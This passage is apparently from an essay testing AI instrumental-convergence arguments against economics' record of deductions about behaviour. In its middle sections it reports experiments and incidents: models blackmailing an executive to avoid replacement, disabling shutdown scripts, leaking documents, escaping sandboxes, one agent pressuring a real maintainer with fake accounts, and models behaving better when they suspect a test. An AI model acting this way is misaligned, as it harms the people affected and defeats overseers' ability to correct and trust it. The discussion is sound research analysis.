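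Friedman's reputation rests partly on people remembering the forecast that came true. In 1974 he wrongly predicted that the price of oil would fall dramatically within six to nine months. In 1980 he told a committee of the British parliament that getting inflation down to single figures would involve "only a modest reduction in output and employment". British unemployment then rose much more than he had suggested. The second miss is more informative because he was applying the same theory as in his successful forecast. The theory implied that unemployment would rise while people still expected high inflation, but it did not specify how long that would last.

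### The rule for money

The advice at the end of the 1967 lecture has fared worse than the argument about unemployment. Friedman wanted the central bank to announce a fixed rate of growth for the money supply and keep to it. He suggested 3 to 5 percent a year for currency plus commercial bank deposits. He argued on practical grounds that a change in policy affects the economy only six to fifteen months later, so officials who respond to today's conditions tend to do too much, too late.

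The link between money and prices comes from an identity:

M × V = P × Y

In the equation MV = PY, M is the amount of money, V is velocity (the number of times an average dollar is spent on output in a year), P is the price level and Y is the quantity of output. If velocity is constant and output grows by 4 percent a year, then 4 percent more money each year keeps prices stable. But suppose velocity falls by 5 percent because people decide to keep more of their money in the bank. Total spending then shrinks by about 1 percent (1.04 × 0.95 = 0.988), so either prices must fall or firms will sell less and lay people off. A central bank that follows the rule will still increase the money supply by only 4 percent.

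The rule therefore needs the auxiliary assumption that velocity is steady or at least predictable. Friedman knew this, and wrote in a footnote that the demand for money was in practice "highly stable", adding that this was partly an empirical judgement. Mankiw and Reis report that for many measures of money, velocity has been unstable over the past few decades. New kinds of accounts and investments have also made it hard to say what counts as money. Most economists have concluded that a fixed target for money would cause large swings in prices and incomes.

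The lecture's deduction about unemployment held up, but its recommended rule did not. The deduction relied on people caring what their wages will buy and learning from experience. The rule relied on a ratio staying steady, which was expected because it had been steady before, but nothing in economic theory guaranteed that it would.

### Patterns that break when someone relies on them

Lucas drew a more general lesson in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists of the time compared policies using large statistical models of the economy, which summarized how people had behaved in the past. But people choose what to do partly by forecasting what will happen to them. A new policy gives them reason to forecast differently, so their behaviour will change and the old statistics will mislead. Lucas accepted that the models were good at forecasting the next few months, but argued that this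 success was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy new machines. If firms think the credit is permanent, they buy somewhat more machines. If they think it will end next year, they also have a reason to buy now instead of later. Using a simple model, Lucas calculated that a credit that comes and goes frequently could have about seven times the immediate effect of a permanent one. For a credit that typically lasts a year and returns after five, the ratio was about four and a half. An economist who had studied only permanent credits would badly underestimate the effect of a temporary one.

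Sargent used American football to make the same point. A team gets four attempts to move the ball far enough forward, and often kicks it away on the fourth. A century of records would show that teams almost never kick on the third, but anyone who understands why they kick can predict that they would start to if the league allowed only three attempts.

The critique doesn't justify dismissing inconvenient data. Almost any pattern might break under some new condition, so that possibility alone isn't evidence that a particular pattern will. Friedman and Phelps said which condition the Phillips curve depended on, why more inflation would change that condition, and which way the curve would then move. People who argue that the good behaviour of today's AI systems can't refute a forecast about stronger ones need to be equally specific.

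Even a specific prediction of this kind can be wrong about timing. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve sharply tightened monetary policy to bring down inflation. If people had believed the Fed and revised their expectations at once, the Phillips curve should have shifted down quickly. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, looked for such a shift and found little evidence of one, at least until 1982.

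## What AI systems have done in tests

Omohundro had to wait much longer than Friedman and Phelps for data that could prove him wrong. Language models can now work as agents, using software tools to carry out a task over many steps. An agent can read its owner's email, find a plan to replace it, and act in response. In tests, some have blackmailed people, disabled shutdown scripts, and accessed computers without permission.

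How far such results support instrumental convergence depends on what else could explain them. A model may have misread unclear instructions. It may be imitating the many stories in its training text about machines that refuse to be switched off. Or its developers may have rewarded it so heavily for finishing tasks that it tries to overcome any obstacle. These explanations imply different experimental results.

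| Explanation | If she changes the model's goal | If she makes the instructions clearer | If she tests a more capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | The same means appear | Little changes, unless obeying is also one of the model's goals | The behaviour becomes more common |
| Unclear instructions | It depends on the wording | The behaviour stops | It becomes rarer, because the model understands better |
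| Imitation of stories | The same means appear if the scene still resembles a story | It may continue | No clear prediction |
| Reward for finishing tasks | The same means appear, but only while a task is unfinished | It becomes rarer if obeying counts as part of the task | It depends on what developers rewarded |

To be good evidence for instrumental convergence, behavior like resisting shutdown also has to appear without prompting. If an experimenter tells a model to reach its goal no matter what, and it then resists an attempt to stop it, she has mostly learned that the model follows instructions.

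The rival explanation hardest to distinguish from instrumental convergence is a habit of finishing tasks. If the model's goal is to finish the task, then anything it does to stay running is a means to that goal, as it was for the chess robot. The two explanations can be distinguished only when no task is left to finish, or when a model gathers power across many tasks for some purpose of its own.

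### Blackmail at an invented company

Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known of these experiments, published in 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*. They had 16 models from several developers handle email at a fictional firm, with permission to send messages without asking anyone. In one version, the instructions made American industrial competitiveness the model's main goal. The model then learned from the emails that the firm was changing its strategy, that an executive planned to replace the model at 5 p.m. that day, and that this executive was having an affair. The instructions did not suggest blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

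When the team then removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models hardly ever resorted to blackmail, so the earlier blackmail wasn't random misbehaviour. In a separate scenario, a conflict over goals was enough to make models leak confidential documents to a competitor, even when nobody planned to replace them.

Instrumental convergence does not easily explain why many models still resorted to blackmail when the emails said that the replacement would pursue the same goal. A system whose only goal was American competitiveness would have had little reason to resist, since its successor would have served that goal just as well. Bostrom allowed for this exception, writing that software may place little value on any one copy of itself. A model playing the part of a threatened machine would behave as these models did.

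The scenario also resembles a thriller, with a secret, a villain and a deadline. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that they had left the models few choices besides harm and failure, and that putting so much useful information in one place may have made the models more likely to use it. Anthropic's summary, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints, attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error. The models did write out such reasoning before acting, but a model imitating a scheming character would also write it.

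In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues directly tested whether training on text about misbehaving AI makes models misbehave. They trained small models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose harmful options more often, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45 to 9 percent. The models were far weaker than Claude Opus 4, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the results make imitation a serious explanation for the blackmail, and the design of the blackmail experiment can't rule it out.

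Unclear instructions also explain some of the blackmail. When Lynch and colleagues added direct orders not to endanger people or use their private affairs as leverage, one blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 percent, and the remaining 37 percent is hard to attribute to unclear instructions.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a much simpler test and reported the first results in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. A model works through simple maths problems on a computer, using a command to request each one. Partway through, it sees a notice that its next request will run a script that shuts the machine down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that the experimenters counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 resisted in 7 of 100 runs even when its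 instructions told it to allow the shutdown.

The larger follow-up study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems. The highest rate was 97 percent, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. But the rates varied greatly between models, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen could well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

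Both the wording and the position of the instruction affected how often models obeyed it. They obeyed it less often when it appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. This surprised the researchers, and it counts against the view that the models were protecting themselves, because a self-preserving system would have the same reason to resist wherever the instruction appeared. The result suggests that the behavior has to do with how models rank competing instructions.

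Researchers at Google DeepMind tested that idea in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote during the maths test and found a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main job. When they added a statement that complying with shutdown took priority over the problems, Gemini stopped resisting shutdown, as did o3 and o4-mini.

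These models showed no strong desire to survive in this setting. A system that cared above all about staying on would not have stopped resisting shutdown because of one added sentence. It is less clear that the original instructions were ambiguous. Suppose a manager tells an employee to finish the accounts, and to leave the building if the fire alarm rings. If the employee disconnects the alarm to keep working, few people would blame the manager's wording. The models seem to have understood the shutdown instruction and given it too little weight.

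Google DeepMind's explanation is also closer to Omohundro's than its title suggests, because his chess robot had no urge to survive either. In the maths test, the prompt gave the models a goal, shutdown would have kept them from reaching it, and some models prevented the shutdown. This is instrumental reasoning about one task and one obstacle, which the notice had pointed out. The broader claim, that training gives a model lasting reasons to avoid shutdown regardless of what it is doing, needs evidence from situations where the model has no unfinished task.

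Omohundro allowed that people could counteract such drives. Here a single sentence was enough, which is reassuring about the strength of the tendency. But the people who wrote that sentence knew what to write because they had already watched the models fail.

### The same means under different goals

Palisade's models were nearly always solving maths problems, so its results can't show whether different goals lead to the same means. Yufei He and colleagues tried to test this in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) with InstrumentalEval, a set of scenarios that give models various jobs and opportunities to copy themselves, hide what they are doing or avoid being stopped. In one case, a model told to make money started copying itself.

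Yufei He and colleagues expected instrumental behaviour to be more common in models trained by reinforcement learning to get results, such as OpenAI's o1, than in models trained mainly to give answers that people rate highly. They found it was roughly twice as common. This fits their prediction, but the two groups of models also differed in size, developer and safety training, so the type of training may not explain the difference. The models were also responding to written scenarios, and a scenario that describes a chance to escape may itself prompt a model to try to escape.

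The benchmark therefore gives some support to the claim that models use the same means to pursue different goals. It is weaker evidence about whether a model would look for those means in a situation that nobody designed to contain them.

### When tests reached the real world

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people uninvolved in the tests. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, was told to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and it ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026),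 it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. Nobody was harmed. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reported that agents running on OpenAI's models had also taken unauthorized actions online.

Mythos 5 came up with the fake-account scheme itself rather than finding one that had been planted, so this case avoids the main weakness of the blackmail experiment. The scheme was a way to gain influence over a stranger in order to win what was essentially a puzzle. Unclear instructions may explain part of this behavior, because the task was to break into things and the boundary between permitted and forbidden targets could have been clearer, but they hardly explain the attempt to deceive a real person.

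Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and some similar incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both faults fit the explanation that training had over-rewarded finished tasks. They also fit Omohundro's argument, in which a chess robot pursues its goal without regard for whom it hurts.

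The similar incidents happened in tests that an outside partner had built for Anthropic. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet, and it broke into real systems. After finding four such cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that software flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to examine more closely, and Claude found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model had no chance to break into anything, so four in 481 million would be a misleading rate. The search does show that serious incidents of this type were rare in Anthropic's testing and training.

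Anthropic's monitoring found a similar pattern. In the September 2026 system card (safety document) for its new model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported catching misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. The misbehaviour served the user's task "rather than pursuing any independent goal", and monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. If these observations are representative, models use forbidden means to pursue the goals people give them, but they have not been seen collecting power for goals of their own.

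### Capability went up and misbehaviour went down

Instrumental convergence suggests that more capable systems should more often use means that serve many goals, because they notice more opportunities and exploit them better. Anthropic's tests of whether models respect the limits of a sandbox allow a rough check of this prediction. A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer that restricts which files and networks a program can reach. The testers deliberately weaken the sandbox, give the model a routine task, and leave something outside the sandbox that would help with the task.

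In tests before its release in November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for the older Mythos 5. Yet Mythos 5.2 is better than Opus 5.5 at finding security flaws. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, while Opus 5.5 found 81.3 percent with its safeguards off.

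*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's test in more detail. The test distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and misaligned use, where the model had no reasonable grounds to think it had permission. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, gives rates from more than 1,700 scenarios.

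| Model | Scenarios with misaligned use |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 | 0.6–1.6% |

The newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios, but mostly went no further. Clearly describing the sandbox and its rules, and telling the models to stop and report when they lacked access, cut attempts to reach outside by 68 to 96 percent. When Anthropic also added a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each action, misaligned use fell to zero for five models and 0.1 percent for Mythos 5. Unclear rules therefore contributed a lot to the behaviour, even in the model that behaved worst.

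These figures contradict any simple forecast that better models will misbehave more. They don't rule out a tendency in Mill's sense, because Anthropic was training its models to respect boundaries while making them more capable. According to 杨, Anthropic thinks this training may have helped but hasn't fully explained the improvement. To isolate the effect of capability, someone would have to compare stronger and weaker models that had received the same training about limits. The figures do show that, in situations like these, whatever changed between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 outweighed any increase in misbehavior from greater capability.

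That conclusion assumes the newer models would behave the same way outside a test.

### Models that suspect a test

Lynch and colleagues found early evidence that models might behave differently when they think they are being tested. In one version of the blackmail experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was in a test. The gap is large, but the runs were grouped by what the model wrote rather than assigned at random, so whatever made it take a scenario seriously may also have made blackmail more likely.

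A gap like this can make a new model look safer than its predecessor even if it would act the same way in real situations. Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the cases it takes to be real and 6.5 percent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, its measured rate is 0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 55.1, or about 16 percent. If its successor is otherwise the same but recognizes 96 percent, the measured rate falls to about 8 percent. The developer would see blackmail fall by about half, but the rate in real situations would still be 55 percent.

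Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and a careful model might raise it routinely. Anthropic therefore also looks at the model's internal workings for signs that awareness of a test affected what it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that, by this measure, awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The essay criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

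XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models did better in the sandbox because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested, though both could be true. The modest rise in Anthropic's measure of test awareness does not easily explain so large a fall, from 25.8 percent to about 1 percent, but that measure covers different scenarios and may miss awareness that leaves no clear trace.

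Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude had been told that nothing around it was real, and a model that believes this has less reason to hold back. The same belief may explain some of the blackmail. A model that treats a scene as fiction might behave well to please the examiner, or badly because that seems to fit the plot. A tester who knows only that the model recognized the test therefore can't tell which way to correct the result.

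### What weak systems can show about strong ones

Even if all these problems disappeared and today's models behaved well in situations they took to be real, some proponents of instrumental convergence would not be reassured. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a weak system with bad goals would cooperate because people could punish it or switch it off, and would stop cooperating once it was strong enough to win, a change he called the treacherous turn.

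Suppose a system values escaping human control at 100, continuing as it is at 10, and being caught and retrained at 0. With a 9 percent chance of escaping, an attempt is worth 9, so the system behaves. It makes the attempt once the chance exceeds 10 percent. Its record up to then would be spotless, and no one could have inferred the threshold from it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current ones. It also lists one limitation of its case as the possibility that "capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale".

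An obvious objection is that the treacherous turn can protect the thesis from any test. Misbehavior by models counts as confirmation, while good behavior can be explained as waiting for a better opportunity. Rent statistics could at least have counted against the views of Ricardo's followers. Someone who reasons this way about AI could keep believing the thesis however long systems went without taking over.

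Part of the objection is unfair, because an inconvenient claim can still be true. A bad system would have a reason to behave well while it was weak, so good behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks. But proponents don't always apply this argument consistently. If weak systems are poor evidence about strong ones, then blackmail by Claude Opus 4 is also poor evidence about superintelligence. A proponent can't count the blackmail as support and dismiss the restraint of Mythos 5.2 as uninformative without a reason to treat the two differently. One such reason may be that a schemer would hide bad behaviour and no system would fake it, but then the proponent has to explain why a competent schemer showed it.

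*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that the evidence suggests some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations. It distinguishes this from the claim that some future systems will probably do so too unless developers intervene substantially, and from the much stronger claim that some will resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The paper questions whether the existing evidence can support that last claim. If a model resists shutdown to finish a maths quiz, that shows little about whether it would still resist if everyone would die as a result.

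The treacherous turn hypothesis also makes predictions about weaker systems. The system in the numerical example knows its chances exactly, but real models often misjudge situations. Developers also run them many millions of times, so a model that was waiting for a good opportunity should sometimes act too early. Before models became good at hiding such attempts, people should have caught some that served a lasting goal of the model's own. They have mostly caught models cheating, exceeding their permissions and deceiving people to complete an assigned task. That is some evidence against the idea that current models are waiting for a good opportunity, but it becomes weaker as new models get better at recognizing when they are being watched.

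## The conditions under which deductions about behaviour proved reliable

Tests on today's AI systems leave it uncertain what much stronger systems will do, so forecasts about those systems still depend partly on deduction. Economists' deductions about behaviour have a mixed record. Their successes and failures suggest that a deduction is more reliable when:

1. The conclusion follows from the constraints people face more than from their motives.
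2. Something penalizes people who depart from the prediction.
3. Researchers have observed the premises at work in simpler settings.
4. The causes that the deduction omits are too weak to reverse the direction of the effect.
5. The prediction concerns the direction of an effect more than its size.
6. The theory rules out things that could have happened.

Conditions that fit a handful of cases are easy to find once the outcomes are known, so the list is only a guide to where a deduction may go wrong. None of the economic successes met every condition.

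### Doing without motives

The law of demand holds even for shoppers who choose at random, because a higher price leaves them with fewer options. Before 2008, forward exchange rates stayed close to their predicted values because traders could profit from any bank that quoted a different rate. An economist could be wrong about what most shoppers or bankers wanted and still get both predictions right.

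The prediction that people will free-ride in experiments depended entirely on the premise that they want only their own gain, because nothing in the experiments stops or removes generous players. Penalties make a deduction more accurate only if they fall on people who depart from what it predicts. When players could fine each other, the fines fell mainly on free-riders, so the prediction became even less accurate.

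Like Olson, Friedman and Phelps could not rely on constraints or penalties to produce the behaviour they predicted. A worker can ignore inflation and keep her job. Their argument probably held up because its premise was familiar: people care what their wages will buy and eventually notice when prices rise. This suggests that a well-established premise about motives can be enough to make a deduction about behaviour reliable.

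People's motives can change with the setting, so evidence for a premise about motives has to come from settings like the one the premise is applied to. Economists had mostly seen selfishness in buying and selling, where a shopper owes a stranger nothing beyond the price, and then assumed that people sharing a common pot would behave the same way. Astronomers could safely reason from the planets to the tides because gravity acts on water just as it acts on planets.

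### A missing cause that reverses the prediction

The dispute over minimum wages shows how a deduction can fail even when its premises about motives are true. In the usual argument, employers hire workers as long as each worker brings in more money than he or she costs. If a minimum wage raises that cost, some workers will cost more than they bring in, and employers will let them go.

This assumes that the employer can hire as many people as it likes at the going wage. Suppose instead that a town has only one employer. Each worker brings it 12 an hour, and to attract n workers it has to pay every one of them a wage of n. Its hourly profit is

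12n − n²

which is largest when it hires 6 people and makes 36. A seventh worker would bring in another 12 but cost 13, because the employer would have to pay her 7 and give each of the other six a raise of 1.

Now the law sets a minimum wage of 9. Nine people are willing to work for that, and each costs only 9, since hiring her no longer means giving anyone else a raise. The employer therefore hires all nine and makes a profit of 27. It doesn't hire a tenth, because it would have to pay everyone 10, and profit would fall to 20. With a minimum wage of 13, the employer would lose money on every worker, so it would hire nobody.

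This employer wants profit and watches its costs, as the usual argument assumes. Yet for any minimum wage above 6 and below 12, the argument gets the direction of the effect wrong because it omits the employer's power over wages. The prediction about an extremely high minimum wage, which Hausman uses to illustrate Mill's method, still holds for this employer.

Only data can show which kind of labour market an employer faces. In April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania stayed at $4.25. Card and Krueger (1994), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in both states shortly before the rise and again about eight months after it. Counting a part-timer as half a worker, the average staff grew from 20.4 to 21.0 in New Jersey and shrank from 23.3 to 21.2 in Pennsylvania. New Jersey restaurants therefore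 gained an average of 2.76 jobs, or 13 percent, relative to those in Pennsylvania. Earlier research had implied a loss of 0.4 to 1.0 jobs per restaurant.

Most of the gain comes from the decline in Pennsylvania, so the result depends on whether New Jersey would also have declined without the new law. Card and Krueger checked this with New Jersey restaurants that already paid $5 or more, which the law hardly affected. These shrank about as much as the restaurants in Pennsylvania. But the gain was only just statistically significant, and employers' power over wages doesn't explain everything they found. Restaurants that hire more people should produce more and charge less, but prices rose faster in New Jersey than in Pennsylvania.

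*The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, by David Neumark and William Wascher, replaced the telephone survey with payroll records from 230 restaurants. Changes in employment varied three times as much in the survey as in the payroll records, which suggests that managers had answered imprecisely. The payroll records showed employment in New Jersey falling by 4.6 percent relative to Pennsylvania, whereas the survey had shown a rise of 17.6 percent for comparable restaurants.

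Card and Krueger (1998), in *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase*, traced the disagreement to a few restaurants owned by one franchisee, who had supplied the original Pennsylvania records. They also found that employment trends differed greatly depending on whether restaurants reported weekly, every two weeks or monthly. Once they allowed for this, the payroll records showed no difference between the states in the growth of hours worked.

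One state's law could not settle the question. *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (Cengiz, Dube and colleagues, 2019) examined 138 increases in state minimum wages between 1979 and 2016. It compared the number of jobs that disappeared below each new minimum with the number that appeared at or slightly above it. If employers raise pay without cutting jobs, the two numbers should match, and they nearly did. Over the five years after an increase, affected workers' average pay rose by 6.8 percent and their employment by 2.8 percent. The employment figure had a standard error of 2.9, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 percent to a gain of more than 8 percent.

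Cengiz and colleagues found no sign that higher minimum wages eliminated more jobs than lower ones, up to about 59 percent of the median wage. They did find signs of job losses in manufacturing and other industries whose products compete with goods from elsewhere, though these estimates are imprecise. They also examined a common statistical method that had produced estimates of large overall job losses, and found that most of those losses were in well-paid jobs, which a minimum wage can hardly affect.

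Neumark still reads the evidence differently. In *Myth or Measurement*, Neumark and Shirley (2021) gathered 70 papers published since 1992 on minimum wages in American states and cities. They asked most of the researchers which estimate best captured their conclusion, and chose one themselves when they got no answer. Of these estimates, 79.2 percent were negative, and 46.2 percent were negative and statistically significant at the 5 percent level. For low-wage industries such as fast food, the figures were 64.5 and 32.3 percent.

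This usefully corrects the common claim that studies find gains as often as losses. But it gives good and bad studies equal weight, and Neumark and Shirley deliberately did not judge which were more reliable. In *Credible Research Designs for Minimum Wage Studies* (2016), Allegretto, Dube and colleagues had replied to an earlier paper by Neumark and two co-authors. They argued that apparent job losses among teenagers mostly reflected trends that began before the minimum wage went up.

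The share of negative estimates also doesn't show how large the losses were. *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss*, from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, describes a newer review that compares each study's employment effect with how much wages rose. Suppose a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage raises affected workers' average pay by 2 percent, and 1 percent of them lose their jobs. That loss is small compared with the 10 percent increase, but it is half as large as the gain in pay.

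The study by Cengiz and colleagues deserves more weight than a count of estimates, because it tracks the affected jobs directly and checks that the number of well-paid jobs doesn't change. It still can't rule out a small loss of jobs. For the moderate increases that American states have tried, the effect on jobs is probably small, and economists still disagree about its direction. The deduction that raising the minimum wage reduces employment is more reliable for minimum wages far higher than any in these data.

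### What a theory rules out

Economists' deductions have usually predicted the direction of an effect better than its size. Players gave fewer tokens when giving cost more, but they never gave as little as the theory implied. Friedman correctly predicted that unemployment would rise while inflation came down, but he was badly wrong about how much. The exception is the forward rate before 2008, where deduction also predicted the size accurately because traders profited from even small errors.

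But a prediction about direction is also more likely to come true by luck, so even a worthless theory that predicts only that something will rise will often be right. Fudenberg and various co-authors have therefore measured separately how much predictable behaviour a theory captures and how much other behaviour it could have fitted just as well.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, call the first of these completeness. Someone who correctly predicts 55 percent of the time whether a share will go up or down is doing very well, whereas an astronomer with the same record for the movements of the Earth would be doing terribly. They therefore compare a theory's error with two others, that of a naive guess and that of the best prediction anyone could make from the same information:

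completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best possible error)

One of their examples is prospect theory, which describes how people judge risks and allows them to give some probabilities too much weight and others too little. *How Flexible is that Functional Form* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) reports an experiment in which people stated the certain sum they considered as good as a given lottery. The naive guess, that people value each lottery at its average payoff, has a mean squared error of 98.32. Prospect theory has an error of 63.75, and even the best prediction has an error of 61.87, because people disagree about the same lottery. Prospect theory therefore achieves 34.57 of the possible 36.45 reduction in error, which makes it 95 percent complete. In the 2019 paper, by contrast, the best model of how people make up random sequences is only 24 percent complete.

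A theory could reach 95 percent by being so flexible that it fits nearly anything. In the 2020 study, Fudenberg and colleagues tested this by generating 100 sets of answers that were random, except that each answer had to lie between the lottery's two prizes and a clearly better lottery could not be worth less than a worse one. When they adjusted prospect theory's three parameters to fit each set, its error averaged 29 percent of the naive guess's error. They call this figure restrictiveness, and it is 0 for a theory that fits everything and 1 for one that never beats the naive guess. Prospect theory thus captured 71 percent of the pattern in the invented answers and 95 percent in real ones, which means much of its success came from flexibility.

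Another model predicts how people play a game they have never seen before. It assumes that each player expects the other to move at random, and tends to choose whatever does best against random moves. The model is 72.7 percent complete, well below prospect theory, but its restrictiveness is 0.930, meaning that it captures only 7 percent of the pattern in invented play. Its success with real players is therefore much better evidence that it describes something true about them.

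A theory can also become more restrictive with little loss of completeness. When Fudenberg and colleagues fixed the parameter for how prospect theory values money, completeness fell from 95 to 91 percent, while restrictiveness rose from 0.29 to 0.49.

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed an older measure in 1991, the share of possible results that a theory fits exactly. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out that two models can each allow half of all possible results even though only one captures a clear regularity. Selten's measure is still useful for very simple predictions.

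All of these measures let a researcher choose a theory's parameters after seeing some of the data, which nobody could do for AI in 2008. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) instead used only parameter values that earlier research had made plausible. Prospect theory kept 66 percent of the completeness it had when fitted to the data. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people give extra weight to disappointing results, kept 3 percent. Expected utility kept 85 percent, but of a smaller amount, since a simple version was only 18 percent complete in the 2020 study.

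Einsiedler found that the general formulas alone ruled out little conceivable behaviour, but that restricting them to plausible parameter values ruled out most of what they allowed. The claim that AI systems will maximize expected utility is even less restrictive than those formulas, because it rules out nothing until someone specifies what the utility depends on. Einsiedler also asks theorists to say in advance which situations a theory covers, and gives the theory credit only for those situations.

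### How the AI arguments compare

The table applies the six conditions to the theorems about keeping options open, the argument that capable AI will have coherent preferences, and the inference from what would be useful to what a system will pursue.

| Condition | Theorems about options | Coherent preferences | From useful to pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints do most of the work | Partly. The world determines which options exist, but nothing stops an agent from switching itself off | No. An inconsistent system can usually go on being inconsistent | No. Greater ability makes power cheaper, but the system still has to want it |
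| Penalties fall on departures | No. Developers are more likely to penalize resisting shutdown than accepting it | Partly. Training penalizes inconsistency where it lowers scores, but few people can run a money pump on an AI system | Partly. Training penalizes systems that don't gather what a task needs, but also those caught exceeding their permissions |
| Premises observed in simpler settings | Partly. Trained agents do pursue unintended goals, but there is no good evidence that training picks among goals at random | Partly. Larger models rank outcomes more consistently, but those rankings did not predict how well models worked | Partly. Models have used forbidden means to finish tasks, but there is little sign of them gathering power for lasting goals of their own |
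| Omitted causes don't reverse the direction | No. If training favours goals that rank shutdown first, most trained agents will shut down | Mostly yes. Training for accuracy and competence probably increases consistency | Uncertain. Scruples, the risk of failure or training to respect limits could outweigh the gain |
| Direction more than size | Yes. The basic result is that at least half of goals favour the larger set of options | Only if the claim is that systems become more consistent, not that they maximize expected utility | Yes for seeking somewhat more power, no for seeking enough to disempower humanity |
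| Something ruled out | Partly. The count over goals is definite, but any single agent's behaviour is compatible with it | No, unless someone restricts what the preferences can be about | Only if proponents say in advance which systems will seek power, and when |

None of the three is supported as strongly by constraints as the law of demand, or by penalties as the forward rate. They are more like the arguments about free riding and inflation, which depended on what people want. The deduction about free riding failed and the one about inflation succeeded, mainly because economists knew the relevant motives better in the case of inflation. Nobody knows the motives of future AI systems nearly as well as Friedman knew that workers care what their wages will buy.

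Every project needs energy, matter and time, whatever its goal, so a defender of instrumental convergence would probably give the arguments a higher score for constraints. But a shortage of these resources limits only what a system can achieve, and a system that didn't care about achieving anything would have no reason to fix the shortage.

Defenders and sceptics would also disagree about which behaviour developers penalise. A defender might say that companies want agents that finish long tasks, so they will discard the ones that give up at the first obstacle and keep the ones that find a way around it. A sceptic would answer that the same companies train their models to respect limits, and that Anthropic's newest models broke out of a weakened sandbox far less often than an earlier model did. Developers penalise both, but they can see whether a task is finished, whereas they can punish a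 forbidden shortcut only if they notice it. The sceptic's answer is therefore strongest for behaviour that is easy to detect.

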